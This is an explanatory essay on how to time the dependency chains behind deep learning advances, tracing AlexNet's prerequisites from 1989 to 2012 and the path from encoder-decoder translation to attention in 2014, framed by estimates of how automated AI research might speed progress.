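# Sequential dependencies behind major deep learning advances

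## What a dependency chain is and how to time one

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Since about 2012 it has produced most of the well-known advances in artificial intelligence, including chatbots. Each advance drew on earlier ones, with researchers adding something to a published method, a chip or a body of data that already existed. Ten years passed between the image-recognition breakthrough of autumn 2012 and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It is less clear whether it had to take that long, or how much sooner ChatGPT would have come if researchers had thought ten times faster from 2012 on.

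If researchers had thought ten times faster, *w* years of waiting for better chips and more data and *a* years of thinking would have taken *w* + *a*/10 years in total. Applied to the decade between autumn 2012 and ChatGPT, this means ChatGPT would have appeared in autumn 2013 if the decade was all thinking, in spring 2018 if it was half thinking and half waiting, and no earlier than it did if it was all waiting. The time saved therefore depends on how the decade was split, and we can work out at least part of that split from dates.

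The question matters in practice because AI systems now do some of the research themselves. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, describes engineers and researchers who delegate larger and larger pieces of their work to these systems. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, try to estimate the effect by imagining companies with the same total computing power but different staff. One company has a week to work instead of a normal laboratory's year, a fifth of the people, and nobody of above-median skill. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that the normal laboratory would match its output in a tenth of the year or less. By the same reasoning, a company with fifty times the staff, all of them world-class and working fifty times faster, should beat the normal laboratory by a factor of at least ten, and his best guess is about twenty.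 The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant AI labour would speed up progress by 2 to 20 times, but stressed how unsure they were. These estimates are all intuitions about hypothetical companies. The history of the field provides a different kind of evidence, because it shows what researchers had and lacked at each point.

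### Networks, training and compute

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and they store what the network has learned. To set them, the training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. It then repeats this with the next example. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates each parameter's effect on the error, came into general use in the mid-1980s.

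*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2012 paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, presented the network later called AlexNet. The network had 60 million parameters and learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took between five and six days on two GPUs. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip originally designed for computer graphics. It suits neural networks because it performs many calculations at once, and most of a network's work consists of multiplications that do not depend on one another.

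Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measure a quantity and FLOP per second measure a rate, but both are often called "FLOPS". Another common unit is the petaflop-day, the compute a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) converts it to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by multiplying that rate by the 86,400 seconds in a day. The blogger Dynomight estimates that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, took around 10²¹ FLOP to train, or about twelve petaflop-days. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half a million times as much as GPT-2.

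GPT-2 is a language model, a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* recounts how Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that statistics could predict English text from the words before it. A language model can write whole passages by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI took a model that had learned to predict a very large body of text and trained it further on people's judgements of its answers. This further training could not begin until the first model existed.

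### Prerequisites and the critical path

A dependency chain is a series of steps in which each step after the first either could not happen or did not happen until an earlier one was complete. What a step needs is its prerequisite, which may be an earlier research result (such as backpropagation), a chip, a dataset, a software tool, or a trained model. AlexNet used photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million labelled images, and needed fast GPU code that its builders had to write themselves. ChatGPT was built on a model that had already been trained.

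Most steps have several prerequisites, which arrive at different times, and a step can't start until the last one arrives. Engineers have planned around this since the 1950s using the critical path method. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989), in *The origins of CPM*, trace the method to a scheduling project begun at the chemical company DuPont in December 1956. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, offered it to managers coordinating many kinds of work toward one goal. A planner lists the activities in a project, how long each will take and which others must finish before it can start. The critical path is the longest chain of activities from start to finish, and its length is the shortest time in which the whole project can be completed. Speeding up an activity therefore shortens the project only if the activity is on the critical path, and only until another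 chain becomes the longest.

This scheme suits construction better than research, because a planner at DuPont could list the activities in advance. Dynomight contrasts the moon landing with language models. American engineers in 1961 knew the physics and roughly what they had to build, whereas nobody in 2000 knew how to make language models much better, what that would cost or how good the result might be. People took small steps, and each step that worked led to another. A dependency chain in research is therefore reconstructed afterwards, and there may have been other routes to the same end that nobody tried.

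### The timing rule

Timing a chain begins with the choice of a start event and an end event, each with a date. The walk then goes backwards from the end:

1. List everything the end event needed, with the date on which each item became available. The latest of these dates is the ready date. The time from the ready date to the publication of the end event is *time after readiness*.
2. If the last item to arrive was a research result, treat it as a new end event and go back to the first instruction. Software follows the same path, since what it mostly takes is people's work.
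3. If the last item was hardware, a dataset or a trained model, the period before it arrived is *waiting time*. It runs back to the latest research result that the step needed, and the walk continues from there.
4. Stop at the start event.

Each month of the chain falls under one heading or the other, so the two always add up to its full length.

In an invented example, a team publishes a new method in 2015. The method needed a research result from 2010, a chip that went on sale in 2012 and a dataset that appeared in 2013. The chain starts with the 2010 result, and the ready date is 2013, when the dataset, the last of the three, appeared. The waiting therefore lasted three years (2010 to 2013), and publication came two years after readiness (2013 to 2015). The chip could have arrived a year later without delaying anything. If the dataset had existed from the beginning, the method would still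 have had to wait for the chip until 2012, so the team would have gained one year instead of three.

If the dataset was helpful but not essential, and the method would have worked somewhat less well with older data, then the last indispensable item was the chip. The ready date moves to 2012, and the same five years divide into two years of waiting and three after readiness. This is the strict count, which includes only the prerequisites the step required. The version with three years of waiting is the historical count, which includes everything the researchers used.

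Neither count is the correct one. The historical count relies on what people did, which their papers usually state, but it treats conveniences as necessities and so tends to overstate how long each advance had to wait. The strict count requires judging what would have worked without some ingredient, and few teams run that experiment. AlexNet's team did report some evidence of this kind, writing that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older type of unit, which trained several times more slowly than the type they chose. Summarising neighbouring units in overlapping groups, which they also did, lowered the error rate by less than half a percentage point. A strict count would probably keep the faster unit and certainly drop the overlapping groups.

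The choice of count affects the answer to the opening question. If the team in the invented example had spent all the time after readiness thinking, and had thought ten times faster, the two years in the historical count would shrink to about ten weeks. The method would appear early in 2013, a gain of 1.8 years. The three years in the strict count would shrink to under four months, and the method would appear in the spring of 2012, a gain of 2.7 years. Both gains are upper limits, because some of the work would have been experiments, which take machine time no matter how fast the team thinks, and because some steps must be done in sequence no matter how many people share the work.

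An earlier attempt to date AI advances shows why a dependency chain has to be traced back one step at a time. *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an Edge essay by Alexander Wissner-Gross, compares the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six famous results.

| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
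| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins at *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects at near-human level | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind's software plays 29 Atari games at human level | 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The algorithms were about eighteen years old on average and the datasets less than three, so Edge concludes that a lack of datasets may have held the field back. Part of this gap comes from how the ages are measured. Most of the systems used a variant of an old algorithm, but the algorithm's age is counted from the original, so the years people spent working out the variant count as years when the algorithm was already available. Watson's documents and Google's web pages were recent because someone had just updated or collected them, but an older collection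 might also have worked. The comparison also leaves out chips. A dataset that appeared two years before a result was the last missing piece only if the necessary chips and intermediate ideas already existed.

### What dates cannot show

Papers appear after the work is done, sometimes long after. This lag distorts the measured interval between two papers only when it is longer for one than for the other. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had begun to hold back some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months. If a method was held back this way but the paper it built on was not, the method would seem to have taken six months longer than it did. Colleagues in the same company may also have known a result well before the public, so its ready date was earlier for them. Differences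 of a few months between publication dates are therefore not very reliable.

The date of an idea can be uncertain by much more than that. MIT FutureTech points out that several people found early versions of backpropagation before it came into general use. Counting from the first discovery will give many more years after readiness than counting from the mid-1980s.

Knowing that something can work is also a kind of prerequisite, though lists of earlier papers, chips and datasets seldom include it. Dynomight calculates that the fastest supercomputer of 2005 could have trained GPT-2 in about six weeks, but nobody then had reason to think the attempt worthwhile. The years that followed look like pure delay only in hindsight. Dynomight imagines a civilisation that has lost everything after 2005 except one fact, that 10²¹ FLOP are enough to train a useful text generator. Its engineers would probably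 build one sooner than ours did.

That supercomputer cost $290 million and belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory, so hardware can be ready for one buyer years before it is ready for another. MIT FutureTech estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about the scale of a current leading model, would cost $12 billion on 2012 hardware and $105 million on 2026 hardware. The 2012 machines were arguably ready for a government but not for a university group. The historical count avoids this problem by taking the machine that the researchers used, while any strict count has to assume a budget.

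The hardest limit is that the dates don't show how people spent the time after the ready date. Two years between a dataset and a method may have gone on thinking, on week-long experiments, or on persuading other people that the approach deserved a try. Waiting time before the ready date can also include persuasion. When Fei-Fei Li was building ImageNet in 2007, a mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far", according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The dataset counts as something the field had to wait for, but it might have come earlier if more people had believed in it.

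Only testimony from the people involved can separate these things, and the closer it was given to the events, the better. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues explained that the networks of the 1980s had lacked data and computation, but by then they had won the argument. The original 2012 text is stronger evidence because they wrote it before they knew how things would turn out. They wrote that their experiments suggested the results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

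## Convolutional networks, GPUs and ImageNet, 1989 to 2012

AlexNet was a much larger version of a kind of network that had worked since 1989. Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories built an early one to read zip codes on US mail. The network, described in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser et al., 1989), had about 9,760 parameters and took three days to train on a Sun workstation, using 7,291 images of single digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. It misread 5% of the 2,007 digits in a separate test set. Nearly 23 years later, AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with the same basic design, also trained by backpropagation.

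### The design

Both are convolutional networks. In an ordinary layer, every unit connects to every pixel, and each connection has its own weight, so a layer of 1,000 units with a 16-by-16 image as input needs 256,000 weights. Trained on only a few thousand digits, such a network would tend to memorise them and fail on new ones.

In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) explained how they cut the number of weights in a smaller, related network. Each unit in the first layer takes input from only a 5 by 5 patch of pixels, and all 576 units in a group apply the same 25 weights and one constant to their own patches. The group therefore responds to one small feature, such as a stroke at a certain angle, wherever it occurs in the image. The layer has four such groups, each detecting a different feature. The next layer averages neighbouring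 outputs in blocks of 2 by 2, which makes the network less sensitive to slight shifts of the digit, and later layers detect combinations of features in the same way. Because units share weights, this network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters.

Sharing weights assumes that a feature worth detecting in one part of a picture is worth detecting elsewhere. This is as true of photographs as of digits, so the design could stay much the same for ImageNet. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) compared methods of reading handwritten characters, and convolutional networks already did better than the alternatives. But the networks grew slowly, and one that LeCun (2006) presented that August had 90,857 parameters, about nine times as many as in 1989. AlexNet, six years later, had 660 times as many as the 2006 network.

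### Rerunning 1989 with the methods of 2022

In a March 2022 post, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested how much better the 1989 network could have been if its builders had known what researchers knew in 2022. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) adapts the post as a teaching exercise.

Karpathy rebuilt the network in modern software. The original digits seem to be lost, so he took MNIST, a later and larger collection of handwritten digits, shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels and sampled the same numbers of training and test examples. Training took about 90 seconds on his laptop's CPU, some 3,000 times faster than the original training run, which took three days. A data-centre GPU was slower, probably because the network is too small to use much of its capacity. The rebuilt network made 82 errors on the test digits, compared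 with 102 in the original paper.

He then changed the method but not the data or the size of the network. Each row of this table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Passes through the training images | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (1989 method, slightly simplified) | 23 | 82 |
| Modern error measure for sorting into categories | 23 | 87 |
| Modern rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 72 |
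| Random shifts of the training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 |

Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step so that no unit relies on particular others. A rectified unit outputs zero when its sum is negative and otherwise outputs the sum unchanged. Switching to rectified units alone helped little, so Karpathy attributed most of the last gain to dropout.

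Modern methods therefore removed about 60% of the errors but took almost four times as long to train, which in 1989 would have meant nearly twelve days a run. Using 50,000 training images instead of 7,291 also reduced errors, from 82 to 54 with the old method and to 24 with the new methods. These figures are a little rough because MNIST is not the original data and Karpathy judged each change by its score on the test digits.

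Researchers in 1989 evidently lacked ideas that would have helped them immediately, on the machine and data they already had. Testing those ideas would not have taken long, since the five runs in the table add up to about four weeks on one workstation at 1989 speeds. But Karpathy knew what to try, and anyone without that knowledge would also have spent time on ideas that failed.

Karpathy tried several more techniques after dropout, including a newer type of image network, but none helped much. Many of the best-known later inventions matter only in much larger networks, where they keep training stable. He concluded that in 1989 he would soon have been stuck without a bigger computer.

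The 1989 network performs about 64,000 multiplications to classify one image, while AlexNet performs about 720 million, based on its published layer sizes. During training, the 1989 network processed 168,000 images and AlexNet processed about 108 million (1.2 million images, 90 times each). By this rough estimate, training AlexNet took about seven million times as much calculation and would have taken the Sun workstation about 60,000 years.

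### Graphics cards

Engineers built special hardware for neural networks in the 1990s, but GPUs, whose development was funded by demand for video games, mattered more. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, credits competition in the games market with lowering the price of GPUs, which can speed up training by a factor of 50 or more.

Until 2007, anyone who wanted to use a GPU for anything but graphics had to write the calculation as a series of graphics operations. Schmidhuber's *2011* (2021) lists an ordinary network from 2004 that ran 20 times faster on a GPU, and a small convolutional one from 2006 that ran four times faster. In 2007 the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, a language much like C in which programmers could write general calculations for its cards. Two years later, Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported training a network of 100 million parameters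 on unlabelled data with GPUs in about a day instead of several weeks.

By 2006 many researchers doubted that backpropagation alone could train networks with many layers, because the error signal fades as it travels back through them. Some groups began to train each layer separately on unlabelled images first. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues at IDSIA, the Swiss AI laboratory that Schmidhuber led, asked whether deep networks just needed longer training. Using a single graphics card and plain backpropagation, they trained an ordinary network of 12 million parameters on continually distorted copies of the MNIST digits. After 114 hours it misread only 0.35% of the test digits, a record. The card ran backpropagation 40 times faster than a standard processor, which would have needed about six months. The difficulty of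 training deep networks with backpropagation had largely been due to a shortage of compute.

The same group then turned to convolutional networks. In January 2011, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described GPU code that ran 10 to 60 times faster than the group's CPU version, with the largest gains for the largest networks. Training took days instead of months. Two of the group's four cards were GTX 580s, the model that AlexNet's team later used.

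### Labelled photographs

Labelled photographs remained scarce even as GPUs got faster. Before ImageNet and a few similar projects, most collections held tens of thousands of images.

ImageNet had its own dependencies. Its categories came from WordNet, a database begun at Princeton University in the 1980s that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups from general to specific, with "husky" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". Fei-Fei Li's team entered the category names into image search engines to collect candidate photographs, which only the web could supply in the numbers they needed. Many of the results were wrong, so the team hired people to check them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks that had opened in 2005. Several workers voted on whether each photograph showed the thing named.

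Li's team, which had started work in 2007, published ImageNet in June 2009. That autumn's version held 8.9 million photographs in 10,184 categories. The annual contest began in 2010, with a smaller set of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, used GPUs to train a convolutional network on ImageNet photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network with eight layers of weights, five of them convolutional, that took colour images of 224 by 224 pixels as input. It was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GTX 580, so they put half of the units on each of two cards and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. Training took five or six days and about 90 passes through the photographs. Random crops and mirror images multiplied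 the training set by 2,048, though the copies were very alike. The team wrote that without these additions, overfitting (memorising the training images) would have forced them to use much smaller networks.

AlexNet used rectified units, which came from a 2010 paper by Nair and Hinton. The output of the older tanh unit levels off when the sum of its inputs is large, so changing a weight has almost no effect and learning slows down. In the AlexNet team's own comparison, a small network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than one with tanh units. AlexNet also used dropout, which Hinton's group introduced in July 2012. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted badly.

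Contest entrants could name five categories for each photograph, and an answer counted as an error if none was right. The Toronto team had an error rate of 15.3% and the runner-up 26.2%. The runner-up averaged several classifiers based on hand-designed features. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which were first trained on all 15 million ImageNet photographs. But a single network trained only on the contest images had an error rate of 18.2%, eight points lower than the runner-up's.

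### Whether the field was only waiting

In 2017, Krizhevsky and his co-authors attributed the long delay to a lack of data and computation, and called ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". If that were the whole explanation, nobody could have done much with convolutional networks before ImageNet, and somebody should have won the ImageNet contest with one soon after the photographs and suitable GPUs were available.

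Other contests in 2011 contradict the first of these. IDSIA's GPU networks won a Chinese handwriting contest in May and a traffic-sign contest in August, and according to Schmidhuber they won two more in 2012 before AlexNet appeared. He led the laboratory and argues that it deserves more of the credit, so he is not a neutral source, but the organisers' figures support him on traffic signs. In the final results of GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, IDSIA's networks identified 99.46% of the signs correctly, compared with 98.84% for people. A rival convolutional network scored 98.31%, and random forests, a method that uses no neural network, scored 96.14%. In January the rival had scored 98.97% to IDSIA's 98.98%, according to GTSRB's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*, so IDSIA was not the only group with a convolutional network that worked well.

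IDSIA's published networks from this period used tanh units, and at least one was trained on a large dataset. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reports training on about 939,000 handwritten Chinese characters in 3,755 classes, which is nearly as many images as in the ImageNet contest and more classes. Training took a few days with a GPU and would have taken over a year without one. GPU networks could therefore learn from a labelled set of about a million images other than ImageNet. But each character was a grey image of 48 by 48 pixels, or 2,304 numbers, whereas an AlexNet input contains 150,528. ImageNet offered large, varied photographs of ordinary things, and winning on those changed minds in computer vision.

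The second expectation also fails. By early 2011, anyone could read how to train a deep convolutional network on a GTX 580, and the contest photographs were available. But an entry using hand-designed features still won the 2011 ImageNet contest. A lack of equipment does not explain the further 21 months between IDSIA's January 2011 report and AlexNet's win in October 2012.

Some of that time went into necessary work. Krizhevsky had to write code for networks that filled two GPUs, and the group had to come up with dropout. Schmidhuber says that rectified units and dropout helped but that vision contests could be won without them. That is true of the contests his laboratory won but doubtful for ImageNet. When Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout, they reported that a single network's first guess was wrong for 48.6% of the photographs without it and 42.4% with it. The winner of the 2010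 contest, which used hand-designed methods, had been wrong 47.1% of the time, so the network was slightly worse without dropout.

Skepticism about neural networks also accounts for some of the delay. Krizhevsky and his co-authors recalled that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Researchers who held this view were unlikely to spend months training a neural network on ImageNet.

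### The two counts

The chain runs from the end of 1989 to October 2012, a little under 23 years. Some of its prerequisites have two plausible dates.

| Prerequisite | Earliest form | Form that AlexNet's team used |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable GPUs | 2004, through graphics operations | CUDA, 2007 |
| Graphics card | GTX 285, early 2009 (slower) | GTX 580, in use by January 2011 |
| Labelled photographs | ImageNet, June 2009 | Contest set, 2010, and full release, autumn 2011 |
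| Rectified units | 1969, according to Schmidhuber | Nair and Hinton, 2010 |
| Dropout | 1990, a related method, according to Schmidhuber | July 2012 |

In the historical count, the last prerequisite to arrive was dropout, three months before the contest result. Because dropout is itself a research result, the count also traces what its inventors used to test it, which included ImageNet photographs and graphics cards. The newest of these was the GTX 580, which became available 18 months before dropout. The count therefore treats the period from the 1989 design to the GTX 580, about 21 years, as a wait for hardware. Another one and three-quarter years passed between the card's availability and the contest result. The count dates the rectified unit to 1969, because the formula was in print by then, and ignores small refinements from the early 1990s.

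Under the strict count, the GTX 580 was not necessary. Cireşan and colleagues found that their program ran only two to three times faster on a GTX 480, one generation before the GTX 580, than on a GTX 285. On GTX 285s, AlexNet would have taken perhaps two or three weeks to train, and it would have needed more cards because each had less memory. Dropout is harder to exclude. Averaging five networks lowered AlexNet's first-guess error by 2.6 points, and the same gain would have brought the network without dropout to about 46% error, just enough to beat the 2010 winner. A narrow win was therefore possible without dropout, but an eleven-point win was not.

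In the strict count, the ready date is June 2009, because nothing available earlier could have replaced the ImageNet photographs. CUDA was already two years old by then. The wait until that date was about nineteen and a half years, and a convolutional network won three years and four months later. If researchers had thought ten times faster throughout, and all the time after June 2009 had been spent thinking, the win would have come about three years earlier, in the autumn of 2009.

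Both counts of the waiting time include the time spent building ImageNet. If someone had started as soon as Mechanical Turk opened in 2005 and worked at the pace of Li's team, the photographs could have been ready by early 2008, about a year after CUDA's release.

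## From encoder-decoder translation to attention, 2013 to 2014

In September 2014, two years after AlexNet, three researchers added a method called attention to a neural network that translated English into French. For each word it writes, a network with attention calculates how relevant each source word is and draws mainly on the relevant ones. The method later became the core of large language models. As with AlexNet, the underlying design was old, and small neural translators much like the 2014 network had existed since 1997.

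### Recurrent networks and the encoder-decoder

AlexNet took images of one fixed size, but sentences vary in length. A recurrent network copes with this by reading one word at a time. Each word enters as a list of numbers, called a vector, and the network keeps another vector, its state, which holds what it has retained so far. At every step it computes

new state = *f*(old state, new word)

using the same weights each time. Forcada (2017), in *Making sense of neural machine translation*, takes "My flight is delayed" as an example. The network first computes a state for "My", then one for "My flight", and so on until the state represents the whole sentence.

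An encoder-decoder joins two such networks. The encoder reads the source sentence, and its last state serves as a summary. The decoder starts from the summary and generates the translation one word at a time, as a language model does, until it predicts the end of the sentence. Training adjusts both networks together to make the correct translations more probable.

Long sentences make training difficult in the same way that many layers do, because the error signal fades as it passes back through the words. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy, the long short-term memory (LSTM). Its units have gates that learn how much of the old state to keep and how much new input to let in.

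### The translators of 1997

*Recursive hetero-associative memories for translation* (Forcada and Ñeco, June 1997) described a network that turned an input string into a state and then unfolded the state into an output string. *Asynchronous translations with recurrent neural nets* (Ñeco and Forcada, June 1997) presented a related network for translations that reorder, drop or insert words. Ñeco and Forcada pointed out that this network also had to learn the alignment, because the training pairs did not show which part of the input matched which part of the output. Attention later solved the same problem.

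These networks learned only simple tasks. Castano and Casacuberta (1997), in *A connectionist approach to machine translation*, also used a recurrent network, on what they called a "simple pseudo-natural" task. Koehn's short history of the field in *Neural Machine Translation* (2017) describes the 1997 models as strikingly similar to modern ones. But their training sets were too small for anything beyond toy examples, and they needed far more computation than computers of the time could provide. Researchers dropped the idea for almost two decades. Forcada calls the encoder-decoder of 2014 "coincidentally similar" to his own model, which suggests that its builders had reinvented his design.

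### The return of neural translation

Kalchbrenner and Blunsom revived the approach in October 2013 with *Recurrent Continuous Translation Models*, which used a convolutional encoder and a recurrent decoder. Training on 144,953 sentence pairs took about 15 hours on three multicore processors, without a GPU. Their first model used one summary of the source sentence for every word of the translation. They noted that this was unrealistic, since each translated word depends more on some parts of the source than on others. Their second model kept separate vectors for short stretches of the source and predicted the test translations much better.

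Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures what share of the single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences in a program's output also appear in a human translation. If the program writes "the black cat sat down" and the human wrote "the black cat lay down", four of the five words match, as do two of the four pairs, one of the three triples and neither of the two four-word sequences. BLEU pools these counts over the whole test set, takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is too short. A perfect match scores 100, but good translators choose different words, so even excellent translations score far lower.

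All scores below are from the same 2014 English-to-French test set. Moses, a standard system that built translations from short phrases, scored 33.30 on it.

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues presented a fully recurrent encoder-decoder in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (June 2014). They trained it for about three days on phrases drawn from 348 million words of text. The network scored candidate phrases for the translation system Moses, which raised the BLEU score to 33.87, but it did not yet translate by itself. They also introduced a gated unit simpler than the LSTM and reported that units without gates gave no meaningful results.

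Three months later, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le at Google did translate whole sentences with neural networks alone, in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014). They used LSTMs with four layers and 384 million parameters, and summarised each source sentence in 8,000 numbers. One GPU could process only about 1,700 words a second, so they spread the network over eight GPUs and reached 6,300. Training took about ten days. A single network scored 30.59 BLEU, and five networks combined scored 34.81, ahead of Moses.

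Part of this success came from feeding in each source sentence backwards, which needed no extra hardware. The reversal put the sentence's first words close to the first words of the translation and made training easier. Without it, a single network scored only 26.17.

### How attention works

In the basic encoder-decoder, the summary is the same size whether the sentence has five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected this was a bottleneck. They had evidence from tests earlier that year, in which a basic encoder-decoder's translations got rapidly worse as sentences got longer.

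Their encoder keeps one vector for every source word instead of a single summary. Two recurrent networks read the sentence, one forwards and one backwards, and the program joins their states at each word. The resulting vector, called an annotation, describes the word in its context. Before the decoder writes a word, it calculates a fresh mixture of the annotations in three steps:

1. A score for each source word *j*: *e*ⱼ = *a*(*s*, *h*ⱼ). Here *s* is the decoder's current state, *h*ⱼ is the word's annotation, and *a* is a small neural network that learns to judge how well the two match.
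2. A weight for each source word: *α*ⱼ = exp(*e*ⱼ) / [exp(*e*₁) + exp(*e*₂) + … + exp(*e*ₙ)]. This formula, called softmax, turns any *n* scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.
3. A weighted sum: *c* = *α*₁*h*₁ + *α*₂*h*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*h*ₙ. The decoder uses *c* in choosing the next word.

Suppose the network is translating "the black cat" into "le chat noir" and has just produced "le". This invented example uses two numbers per annotation, while the real annotations have 2,000 each.

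| Source word | Annotation | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |
| black | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| cat | (2, 3) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |

The weighted sum is 0.042 × (1, 0) + 0.114 × (0, 1) + 0.844 × (2, 3) = (1.73, 2.65), which is close to the annotation of "cat", so the decoder writes "chat". The decoder's state then changes, which changes the scores. If "black" now scores 3 and "cat" scores 1, the sum becomes (0.27, 1.19), close to the annotation of "black", and the decoder writes "noir".

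Because the mixture is a weighted sum, every score affects the result a little, so the network can learn the alignment from sentence pairs alone. If the network picked only the highest-scoring word, a slight change in a score would usually alter nothing, and backpropagation would give no indication of which direction was better. The mixture also helps with grammar. In translating "the man" as "l'homme", the decoder needs information from "man" as well as "the" to choose between *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'*.

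Attention requires extra calculation because the network scores every source word for every word it generates. Bahdanau and colleagues thought this acceptable for sentences of 15 to 40 words but warned that the extra calculation might limit other uses.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio compared networks with and without attention, training each on the same text and on one GPU. The networks' vocabulary held only the 30,000 most frequent words in each language, so the researchers also reported scores for sentences without rarer words.

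| System | Training time | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, known words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 4.5 days | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention | 4.6 days | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, trained longer | 10.5 days | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | – | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Attention added almost nine points in the same training time, even though the network with attention was slower and completed only half as many training steps. Its translation quality did not drop even on sentences of 50 words or more. The longest-trained network scored about two points below a single Google network, using roughly an eighth of the GPU time. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different vocabularies and possibly different GPUs, but it suggests that a better method could replace a lot of hardware.

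The rest of the field soon adopted neural translation. According to Koehn, only one entry in the 2015 annual translation contest was purely neural. In 2016, neural systems won for almost every language pair.

### Bahdanau's account

In December 2024, Andrej Karpathy published an email from Dzmitry Bahdanau explaining how the idea came about. Bahdanau was an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal and doubted that a single vector could hold a whole sentence. His first design had two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and one through the translation, and accounted for every path they might follow. With five weeks of the internship left, he judged this too hard to program. He then tried two cursors that moved in step, which worked to some extent but struck him as inelegant.

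The third design let the decoder learn which parts of the source sentence to focus on. Bahdanau traced the idea to translation exercises at school, in which his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts. The design worked on the first try. The group hurried to publish because it knew Google's team was ahead with a model that ran on eight GPUs, while the group's own model ran on one.

Bahdanau considered attention a nearly obvious idea, delayed until GPUs were fast enough for people to take deep learning seriously. He wrote this about eight years later, when attention was widely used and could easily seem obvious. His account of the five weeks is better evidence because it describes events he took part in. If he remembered them correctly, one intern got from a working encoder-decoder to attention in a matter of weeks.

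### Similar work in 2013 and 2014

Alex Graves had already used a more limited form of attention in 2013, in a network that produced handwriting from typed text. Sutskever and colleagues credit him with introducing the mechanism. His network's focus could only move forwards along the text, which suits handwriting but not translation, where word order often changes.

Two more groups published related designs about six weeks after Bahdanau's. In *Memory Networks*, submitted on 15 October 2014, Weston, Chopra and Bordes described a program that stores sentences and looks them up to answer questions. To answer "Where is the milk now?", it finds "Joe left the milk", then "Joe travelled to the office", and answers "office". The program picks the highest-scoring sentence at each step, so its training data needed labels for the supporting sentences. A 2015 version used weighted sums and no longer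 needed those labels, as *Working Memory Networks* (2018) recounts.

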